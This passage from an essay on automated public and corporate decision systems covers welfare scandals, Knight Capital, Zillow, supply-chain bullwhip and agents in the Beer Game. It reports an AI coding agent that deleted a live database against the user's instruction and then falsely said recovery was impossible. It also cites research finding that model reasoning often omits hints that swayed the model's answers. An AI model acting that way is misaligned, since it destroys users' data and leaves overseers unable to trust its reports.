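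In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models questions that included a hint about the answer, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint in cases where it had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Auditors should therefore test the reasons a model gives. If a model recommends cutting a benefit and cites a double payday, an auditor can change the claimant's surname, leave the wages the same, and see whether the recommendation changes.

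Rerunning a decision is harder too. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to an open model 1,000 times, at a setting meant to make the output repeatable, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of how servers process requests in batches. The company's engineers fixed this and then got 1,000 identical answers, so money and effort can solve the problem. Suppliers also update models without changing their names. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the chatbot flatter its users. An agency can often pay for a dated version that stays fixed, but the supplier may retire that version before an appeal is over.

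AI agents can take many actions in sequence. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, former officials at UNESCO and in Slovenia's government, argue that when each step builds on the last, the causal trail is lost by the time anyone notices harm. They cite the Arkansas system, which they say not even its creators could fully explain. The example is weak because lawyers did trace faults in that system. An agent's actions are also, in principle, easier to log than a clerk's telephone calls. The concern is better founded where logs have gaps. If an agent takes 20 steps and the agency has a 99% chance of properly recording each one, independently of the others, about 18% of cases will have at least one step missing.

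Language models can also introduce errors into the audit itself. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review covered the automated, non-AI system that penalises jobseekers for missing appointments and other obligations. One of its main criticisms was that people could not trace the system's rules to the legislation. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited publications that did not exist and included an invented quotation from the court case that ended Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still held.

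That may be true, but readers had no good way to tell which parts of the analysis someone had checked. Rudge could find the errors because citations are public, but he could not have checked a claim that rested on the department's confidential files.

### Rights to an explanation

Several laws give people a right to know the reasons for decisions about them. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and may not just say that their score was too low. A 2016 French law lets citizens ask which data an algorithm used in an administrative decision about them and how it weighted each item. The law applies both to fully automated decisions and to those where an algorithm only assisted.

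The EU's GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years about whether this included a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the customer's data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may be.

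This kind of explanation would help the woman with the late wages more than the weights in a regression. If the agency told her that she would have kept her £600 with only one wage payment in April, she would know what to dispute. The court also ruled that a company can't withhold information just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. That procedure would have helped the families in Idaho.

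Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It applies where the decision significantly affects someone and other EU law does not already provide the right. Unlike the GDPR's rule, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a caseworker who relied on a score. But it covers only systems that meet the Act's definition of AI, which probably excludes systems like MiDAS and Robodebt.

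Critics of these rights doubt that explanations do much good. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, two British scholars of technology law, argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm mostly want someone to act, and that outside audits may help them more than explanations. The South African case supports part of their argument, since an applicant who knew exactly why the bank check had rejected him still could not submit the evidence that would have corrected it. But an explanation often reveals the error in the first place, and the people who need one can rarely commission an audit.

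### Whether AI can make administration easier to inspect

Some legal scholars think AI could improve scrutiny of decisions. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that philosophers including John Zerilli have asked whether critics apply a double standard when they demand fuller explanations from machines than people can give. A caseworker's stated reasons can leave out what influenced her. An auditor can check what influences software by changing one detail in a file and running it again, thousands of times if needed, but can't repeat a caseworker's decision that way.

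In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that modern problems need expert agencies, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. American law has responded by requiring more and more procedure, which has itself become hard to follow. The US environmental regulator took three years to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles, and had to process 700,000 public comments and write a 200-page preamble. Caputo argues that AI could let a judge or a citizens' group query such a record directly and find the assumptions on which the decision depends, at a fraction of today's cost.

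This is plausible, and such help could have been useful to the Robodebt royal commission, which had 958,000 documents. The commission would still have needed its legal power to obtain them. A language model can't find an objection in a document that the agency withheld or never wrote. As Deloitte's client found, the people doing the scrutiny would also have to check the model's work.

Much of the advantage therefore depends on what the agency records. Caputo proposes a dossier for every AI system, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, similar to what bank supervisors already expect lenders to keep for their models. A case file would need more detail. For the £600 benefit, the dossier and case file together would have to include at least the following.

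| What the agency records | What an outsider could then establish |
|---|---|
| The wage data as they stood on the day, and their source | Whether the decision rested on a wrong or misleading fact |
| The model version, its instructions and the 0.7 threshold | Whether the same case gives the same result again |
| The score, the recommendation and the notice sent to her | Whether the stated reason matches the system's behaviour |
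| Each action by an agent, and who authorised it | When someone decided to cut the payment and pass on the debt |
| What the caseworker saw and changed, and how long she took | Whether a person reviewed the case or only signed it off |
| Error rates by group, before launch and after each update | Whether people in her position face more mistakes |
| Appeals, with their results and the reasons for them | Whether the agency keeps repeating a fault |

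Caputo would also treat some updates to a model as changes to the rule it applies, and require the agency to go through a legal process before making them. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 would be an obvious candidate, because it takes money from people whose circumstances have not changed. Retraining the model on new data can have the same effect without anyone choosing it, and an agency would notice only if it ran the old and new versions on the same cases.

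In return, Caputo wants courts to give more weight to decisions by agencies that have audited their systems to a set standard. This would reward agencies for testing, and one good evaluation could serve thousands of cases. But it could also give a bad system legal protection if the auditors are weak or the standard omits something important. HMRC's pilot of its child benefit checks was large and careful, yet it missed the problem in Northern Ireland. The pilot also included a payroll check that managers later removed, so a court that deferred to it would have relied on an evaluation of a different system from the one HMRC went on to use.

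Detailed records also have drawbacks. They contain sensitive information about claimants that the agency must protect, and timing every file may push caseworkers to look busy instead of thinking. But people making discretionary decisions have never left records this complete, and an agency that already runs its decisions through software can keep most of these records cheaply. Michigan's agency could have checked its fraud findings against the facts at any time in the 22 months that MiDAS ran unattended.

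## Stopping, correcting and undoing automated decisions

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but some people it had wrongly accused were still waiting for compensation in 2024. An institution needs four abilities, and it can have the first, switching off a faulty system, without having the others.

| Ability | In the benefit case | What the agency needs |
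|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | The software makes no more cuts tonight | Someone with the authority to switch it off, and another way to pay people |
| Correcting future decisions | The software no longer treats late wages as extra income | Knowledge of the fault and a tested fix |
| Finding and changing past decisions | The agency identifies everyone with a double payday and restores their benefit | Records of the data and rules behind each decision |
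| Repairing the harm | The agency recalls the debt from the collection firm and pays for overdraft charges or a lost flat | Money, and evidence of what each person lost |

The last two are usually the hardest because they depend on old records and on events outside the agency. Robodebt refunds, for example, returned people's money but did not compensate them for what they had gone through to pay it.

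### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose a system makes $N$ decisions a day, a share $e$ of them are wrong, and it runs for $D$ days before someone detects the fault and stops it. The number of wrong decisions is

$$W = N \times e \times D$$

If an agency makes 2,000 automated decisions a day and 2% are wrong, after 400 days it will have 16,000 cases to reopen among 800,000 decisions. If the errors share no obvious pattern, officials will have to check every file. At 20 minutes per file, just finding the errors would take about 160 people working full time for a year.

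Halving the error rate reduces $W$ as much as halving the detection time does. But detection time often matters more, partly because it varies so much. A good team might cut a model's error rate from 2% to 1%, whereas faults in automated systems have lasted from 45 minutes to 20 years.

The harm from each mistake also tends to grow until someone corrects it, as rent goes unpaid and debts collect interest. If an uncorrected mistake does harm $c$ per day, the total harm by day $D$ is roughly

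$$H = \frac{N \times e \times c \times D^2}{2}$$

because people affected on the first day wait $D$ days for a correction and people affected on the last day hardly wait at all. Halving the error rate halves this total, but halving the detection time cuts it to a quarter.

| Error rate | Days until detection | Wrong decisions | Days people spend under a wrong decision, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
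| 2% | 400 | 16,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 1% | 400 | 8,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 2% | 200 | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| 2% | 30 | 1,200 | 18,000 |

These figures assume that the agency corrects every case on the day it finds the fault, which is very optimistic. A low error rate can also delay detection, because rare mistakes produce fewer complaints. A system that is wrong in 0.1% of cases would still produce 16,000 wrong decisions over 22 years.

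The error rate matters more when a mistake does all its damage immediately. If a system wrongly denies urgent care to a dying patient, finding the error a week later does not help that patient.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, used software that followed fixed rules to send customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A mistake in updating the software cost the firm more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC.

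In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the full order had gone through. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anyone activated the function, it would keep sending orders even after the full order had gone through.

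In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, intending to delete the Power Peg code. A technician installed the new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The programme began on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders marked with the reused switch reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg.

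Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. Senior staff saw the positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, trading would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

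Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so they began to run it too. The firm had no instructions telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight could eventually stop the orders and correct its software, but it could not undo most of the trades. In the 2010 Flash Crash, exchanges had decided which trades to cancel only afterwards, and they then tightened their rules on mistaken trades. Under the new rules, if an error affected 20 or more stocks, exchanges would generally cancel only trades priced at least 30% above or below a reference price. Most of Knight's trades were within that limit, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

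This was harsh on Knight, and it gave some traders a windfall from an obvious mistake. But a pension fund that had sold shares to Knight might already have spent the money on other shares, and cancelling the sale would have passed part of Knight's loss to the fund. Under the fixed rule, everyone knew quickly which trades were final, and the loss stayed with the firm that could have prevented it.

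Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with another trading firm the next year. It also paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets. Ten months before the disaster, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million by accidentally trading on test data. It fixed the system responsible without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

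### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Knight bore most of the losses from its own mistake, but the Dutch tax authority's mistakes harmed parents who received childcare benefits, and the government is still repairing the damage.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications for risk. It trained the model on past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff received no explanation of why an application had a high score.

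The law required parents to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. The tax authority took this to mean that a parent who could not prove during a check that she had paid her full share was entitled to nothing for that year. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused her a normal payment plan. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law for years, but in October 2019 it ruled that the authority could have reclaimed a proportionate amount instead.

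People disagree about how much of the damage the model caused. Amnesty presented the case as an example of discrimination built into an algorithm. A parliamentary committee put more weight on the strict law and on failures by ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after the committee's report. Many families also came under suspicion without the model, because fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers.

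The strict rule seems to have caused most of the financial damage, while the model influenced which families suffered it. If the authority had reclaimed only €200 from the mother, a biased check would still have been discrimination, but it would not have ruined her. If the authority had kept the strict rule but chosen families at random, it would have ruined other families instead.

The authority could have acted sooner. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, advised that it had wronged about 300 parents who used one childminding agency and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the national recovery scheme began only in 2020.

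More than 69,000 people applied to the scheme. Officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a progress letter to the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Parents they recognised as victims, roughly 40,000 by government counts, received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average. The scheme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers published by the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). That is about €100,000 per applicant, including those who were not victims, though the total also covers costs such as clearing debts, helping children and running the scheme. The government expects the final bill to be no more than €11.6 billion.

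The €30,000 minimum spared parents from having to prove small losses. But it also gave people with doubtful cases a good reason to apply, so parents with large losses waited longer. Many are still seeking compensation for additional damage. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the flat-rate procedure for such claims does not presume further damage if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years, so that parent has to provide more evidence.

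The government aims to finish compensating victims by the end of 2027. Members of the Dutch House of Representatives suggested in their questions that its promises to speed up had lost all credibility, because some parents had been waiting since 2020, but the government did not change the date.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework uses fixed rules to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or do not apply for enough jobs. The Deloitte review with the invented citations covered this system. After repeated failures, an official decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official records that they had none, the software can cancel their payment at once. The person then loses four weeks' income and has to apply again.

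Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment at this point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which required officials to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon, for example, might deserve to keep the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that neither the software nor the officials' procedures changed.

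The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had prepared the new law, thought it merely reflected existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" but accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change.

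Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The cancellations averaged little more than one a day, so they would not have shown up as a sudden jump in the numbers. Almost half of those affected were Indigenous Australians, who made up only 16% of people in the main employment programme.

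Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, but the department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. If the cancellations happened at a steady rate, more than a third came after that warning. The department spent the time seeking legal advice and received a draft in March 2024. People who depended on the payment for food and rent bore the risk while the department waited, though waiting for advice can be sensible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department should have acted once it had the draft, well before July 2024.

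The July pause also did not cover a related power, under which another 45 people lost payments automatically. DEWR did not pause that power until September. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning jobseekers that they might lose their payments under the power DEWR had paused in July.

The department had trouble correcting the software as well. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error that kept people in the penalty phase for too long. The department did not release a fix until 2023, and the repairs caused a new error that imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people.

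When the department tried to correct past cancellations, it had no lawful decisions to return to, because officials had never considered whether each cancellation was appropriate. It tried to work out what an official would have decided, and offered compensation only where the person would have kept the payment. It used a general compensation scheme because, according to DEWR, there was no practical remedy under social security law.

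By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445, or close to four weeks of the basic unemployment payment. Anyone who had also paid for a loan or a missed bill had to make a second claim, sometimes with evidence from three years earlier. The department's approach avoided paying people who would have lost their benefit anyway. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman called it neither fair nor reasonable, because the agencies had made the mistake but jobseekers had to do much of the work to prove its effects.

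The department has since changed its approach. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* acknowledges that the department was at fault, and in October 2026 it planned to start inviting people to claim, using its own data to find those most likely to qualify. The government has also set aside A$44 million to fix the system, and The Point (2026) reports that most of the money will go towards human decision-makers.

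The department resumed two other paused powers on 26 October 2026, including the cancellation of payments to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. Welfare groups objected that the department had not shown its safeguards were adequate. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the now-resumed rules in one year before the pause. That figure includes lawful cancellations, but it suggests that the 964 people may be a small part of the problem.

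Cancellations for persistent failures remain on hold until the department has the officials and safeguards to make the decisions properly. Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, expects them to resume in early 2027, almost five years after Parliament changed "must" to "may".

### What makes withdrawal difficult

In 2022 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab published a study of 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was doubt about whether the system worked. Court cases, protests and critical press coverage also contributed, often in combination. Hackney, a London council, abandoned a model for identifying children who might need help, because the data were too uneven to produce consistently useful results.

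The study is evidence that governments can abandon software after buying it. But the researchers examined only systems that had been stopped, so they could not show how many faulty ones were still running. Cancelling a system also doesn't reopen the decisions it has already influenced.

Automated decisions are easiest to withdraw when the institution has an alternative ready. In August 2020, after the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams, the exam regulator used a statistical formula to set final grades. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the results four days later and used the teachers' grades instead, except where the formula had given a higher one. It could act that fast because schools had already submitted their grades. By then, some universities had filled their courses, and some students had to wait a year for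 a place.

A welfare agency that has used software for ten years may no longer be able to calculate benefits by hand, because the caseworkers who knew how have left and new staff have only learned to use the software. The agency could not then stop the software without also stopping payments. HMRC had a milder form of this problem when it expanded its child benefit checks without the experienced staff who had worked on the pilot.

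Agencies also lose records when they overwrite the data behind old decisions. Keeping every version costs money and means holding more personal information for longer, which data protection law discourages.

Contracts can add to the cost of stopping an automated system. An agency may owe fees for years after it stops using the system, or need the supplier's help to extract its own data. A contract that lets the agency leave and take usable records with it will probably cost more at the start, and officials may find it hard to defend spending money on a failure they hope to avoid.

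Governments may also have budgeted for the savings from an automated system, as happened with Robodebt. A minister who cancelled the scheme would have had to explain the resulting gap in the budget. Much of the expected saving came from debts that people did not owe, but the budget did not show this until the government had to repay the money.

Some payments and trades become legally final. Once a bank transfer has settled, the sender usually needs the recipient's consent or a legal claim to get the money back. This protects a shopkeeper who has already handed over the goods, but an agency that overpays thousands of people can't simply reverse the payments and may have to recover each overpayment as a debt. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments, which arrive within ten seconds, so staff have very little time to catch a mistake.

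### When an agent changes live records

AI agents can also make mistakes harder to correct by altering or deleting the records an institution would need. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent not to make further changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

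When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He tried one, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

The agent could ignore Lemkin's instruction because it was still technically able to change the records, and its answer about recovery was no evidence of whether the data could be recovered. An institution needs permissions that the agent can't change, and backups that staff can inspect without relying on the agent. The incident involved one user's project, so it is weak evidence of how often agents delete data, and people delete databases too.

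Restoring a database reverses only what happened inside it. Suppose an agent wrongly cuts 500 people's benefits on a Tuesday morning and staff restore Monday night's records. People and firms still have the letters and debts the agent sent them, and the restoration also erases every legitimate change made on Tuesday, including new addresses and corrected claims.

### Preparing to reverse decisions

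An institution can limit the damage from a faulty system by releasing it in stages. If a welfare agency that makes 2,000 decisions a day first uses new software for only 1% of them, an error rate of 2% produces about 12 wrong decisions in the first month instead of 1,200. However, the agency has to run two systems at once and wait longer for any savings, and 600 decisions a month are too few to reveal most rare faults.

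For a gradual rollout to reveal faults, the early cases must also resemble the later ones. Knight installed its new software on a few servers at a time over several days, but the orders that triggered the fault arrived only on 1 August, so the gradual installation did not reveal it.

Limits on spending or volume work without anyone having to understand the fault. A broker's system can block new orders when its positions pass a fixed sum, and a benefits agency can halt the nightly run if it would cut far more payments than usual. These limits will sometimes stop legitimate work. A broker may have unusually large positions on a frantic trading day, when its customers most want to trade, and a benefits agency may have to cut many payments at once after a real change in the law. Limits are also poor at catching slow mistakes, such as one unlawful cancellation a day, which would never have set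 off an alarm based on volume.

Delaying an automated decision gives the affected person a chance to catch a mistake. HMRC now allows families a month before it suspends their child benefit, but this means it keeps paying some people whose benefit it should have cut at once. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they suspect fraud. A longer hold can protect a customer's savings, but it can also delay the purchase of a house. In fast trading, a delay long enough for a person to check each order would make the service useless, so firms have to rely more on limits.

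A rollback plan needs testing before anyone depends on it. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other firms' code, accidentally deleted its live database. Staff then found that several of their backup methods had not been working, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data. Regular practice at restoring from backups would probably have exposed these failures, but it takes staff time and requires a second system to restore the data to.

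A good test for a benefits agency would include reversing wrong decisions as well as restoring files. The agency could wrongly cut the benefits of 100 invented claimants and measure how long staff take to find them, restore the payments and recall the debts. It would also have to keep some caseworkers practised at calculating benefits by hand, which uses up part of the money automation was supposed to save.

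## Fragility in organisations and supply chains

An agency that lets go of the caseworkers who can calculate benefits by hand saves money in normal times but becomes more fragile.

An organisation can become more fragile while making fewer mistakes. Suppose a retailer has 100 warehouses, and each week 5 of the 100 managers order too little, for unrelated reasons. A warehouse that runs short borrows from a neighbour, so each mistake costs only £10,000, or £50,000 a week in total. The retailer then replaces the managers with one forecasting system. The system orders too little in only 1% of weeks, but it does so for every warehouse at once. No neighbour has stock to lend, so each shortage costs £100,000 and a bad week costs £10 million, which averages out at £100,000 a week. The system makes a fifth as many mistakes as the managers did, but its mistakes cost twice as much in total. The retailer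 also has a 59% chance of getting through the first year without a bad week, so it may think the change a success.

### Complex interaction and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful people are. Two conditions make a system prone to them. One is complex interaction, meaning that small failures can combine in ways no designer or operator foresaw. The other is tight coupling, meaning that the parts have so little slack between them that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

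He developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed there, and three of them had failed before, according to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training.

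A system is at high risk only if it is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand why it failed even if they can't stop the flood. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take a class and a dean can delay a bad decision. Perrow grouped welfare agencies with universities, but automation can make them tightly coupled. When one overnight run changes payments, sends letters and passes debts to collectors, there is no longer a pause in which a clerk might notice a problem.

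Automation removes slack in stock as well as in time and staff. A common rule for how much spare stock to keep is

$$S = z\,\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error in the weekly sales forecast, $L$ is the number of weeks a delivery takes, and $z$ is higher the less often the firm is willing to run out. Take a shop that sells 400 boxes a week, with $\sigma = 100$, $L = 4$ and $z = 2$. It keeps 400 spare boxes, a full week's sales. If better software halves the forecast error, the shop can keep 200 boxes and run out no more often than before, which is a real saving. But a strike that stops deliveries for a week, which the old stock would have covered, now empties the shelves by the middle of the week. The forecast error in the formula comes from ordinary weeks and says nothing about strikes.

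Perrow's theory also explains why it is hard to decide who should control an automated system. Tight coupling favours central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and act fast enough. But when the system's parts also interact in complex ways, people on the spot need discretion, since only they can make sense of an unexpected combination of faults. Institutions that automate usually choose central control, as Australia did when it stopped aged-care assessors from overriding its software.

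Perrow's theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. *Accidents, Normal* attributes the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. Robodebt also resulted from such mistakes. A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely through training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces and found that Perrow's fitted better. Nuclear forces are a severe test, but few benefits agencies or retailers resemble them, and most can still add slack if they are willing to pay for it.

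### How ordering errors grow

Supply chains can turn a small change in demand into a large change in orders, even if every firm follows a sensible rule. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery each handle 100 cases of beer a week and keep half a week's sales in stock. Customers then start buying 110 cases a week. The shop orders 110 to replace what it sold, plus 5 to raise its stock from 50 to 55. The wholesaler sees an order of 115 and can't tell that part of the increase is a one-off, so it raises its own stock too and orders 122.5.

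Each stage magnifies the rise it sees by 1.5. After four stages, the increase is

$$10\% \times 1.5^4 \approx 51\%$$

If each firm kept a full week's sales in stock, the factor would be 2 and the brewery would increase production by 160%. Production would then fall, because the extra orders stop once every firm has restocked.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Brewery makes |
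|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 115 | 122.5 | 134 | 151 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 107.5 | 100 | 83 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 111 | 117 |

The brewery might hire staff in week 1 and lay them off in week 2, although its customers wanted only 10% more beer. Economists and engineers call this the bullwhip effect. Software that applied the stock rule perfectly would produce these swings, whereas a brewery manager might phone the shop and ask what was going on.

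### Language models in the Beer Game

Since the 1960s, business students have learned about the bullwhip effect by playing the Beer Game, a simulation that began at MIT. Four players each run one stage of a supply chain. They can't talk to each other, deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts a 2006 finding by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue that showing players each other's stock reduced the swings in orders but did not remove them.

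In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents running on language models. The agents played each version of the game 30 times, with each run lasting 25 simulated weeks, and the researchers compared their costs with those of student teams from Georgia Tech.

| Agents | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
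|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

All these agents beat the students on average, and the small Qwen model beat them by 77% with no special preparation. Some older models had costs roughly twice the students'. But GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its own average and well over the students' average. Comparing that run with the students' average is a little unfair, since some student teams must also have done worse than average.

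Customers bought the same amounts in every run, so the differences came from the agents. Their orders varied from run to run even when demand was constant. The variation was small at the retailer and larger at each stage towards the factory, and it grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Asking the model for each order up to 100 times and using the most common answer didn't help, because the agents tended to repeat the same mistakes, such as ordering too much after a shortage and ignoring beer that was already on its way.

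Two remedies worked much better, though both are harder to use outside a game. The spending limit was set at twice total customer demand, which a real firm would know only afterwards. The special training used the experience of all four stages to train one shared model. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Real supply chains mostly consist of separate companies that don't show each other their costs, so separate training would be the easiest kind for them to do.

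*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), another Beer Game study, also found that short-sighted ordering by language-model agents contributed to the bullwhip effect, but it reported that the agents' decisions were steadier than people's. Both findings could be true, since agents can differ from one run to the next and still differ less than human teams do. The game has a single product and a well-known pattern of demand, so a good score is weak evidence of how the same agents would handle a bankrupt supplier.

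### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars by acting on its price forecasts at scale. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold houses. It estimated prices with statistical models trained on past sales, and in early 2021 it began using its online estimate as an opening cash offer for some houses, subject to an inspection.

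In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, it reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get (Zillow Group, 2021). It announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on houses it had not yet bought. Many of those were presumably already under contract, so the company kept buying after it had stopped trusting its prices.

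Spread over the 9,680 houses Zillow bought that quarter, the $304 million comes to about $31,000 each. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by something like 8%. That would be an ordinary mistake for a family buying one house. If Zillow's errors had been unrelated to one another, the houses it bought too cheaply would have offset the others. With typical errors of 10% on single houses, the average error over all 9,680 would have been about 0.1%. Instead, the same misreading of the market affected thousands of purchases. Sellers made this worse, because an owner is more likely to accept an offer that is too high.

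Forecasting was only part of the problem. Zillow had at first blamed a shortage of labour, and it did have more houses than it could renovate and resell. Delays meant that forecasts had to stay accurate for longer, and prices more than six months ahead proved too hard to predict. Managers, not the model, chose to buy three times as many houses as the company was selling. Rich Barton, the chief executive, still blamed the closure mainly on how unpredictable house prices were.

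Zillow survived because its main business, advertising for estate agents, did not depend on buying houses. The division that included advertising made a profit of $130 million in the same quarter, and the company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. Knight Capital had no comparable financial cushion when its trading software failed.

### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage that many banks, shops and public bodies use to run their systems. On the night of 19 October 2025, non-AI automation caused a fault in one of its databases, DynamoDB, which started an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region.

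Customers' software finds DynamoDB through an address record, and AWS uses software to keep hundreds of thousands of these records up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program writes plans for the addresses and three copies of another program apply them, so that the work continues if a copy fails. That night, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was the latest before it started, but by the time it reached the DynamoDB record, a second copy had applied a newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow copy replaced the new plan with its old one, and the second copy then deleted that old plan, which left the record empty and the software unable to repair it.

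| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The DynamoDB address disappears |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the outage to the address system |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the address |
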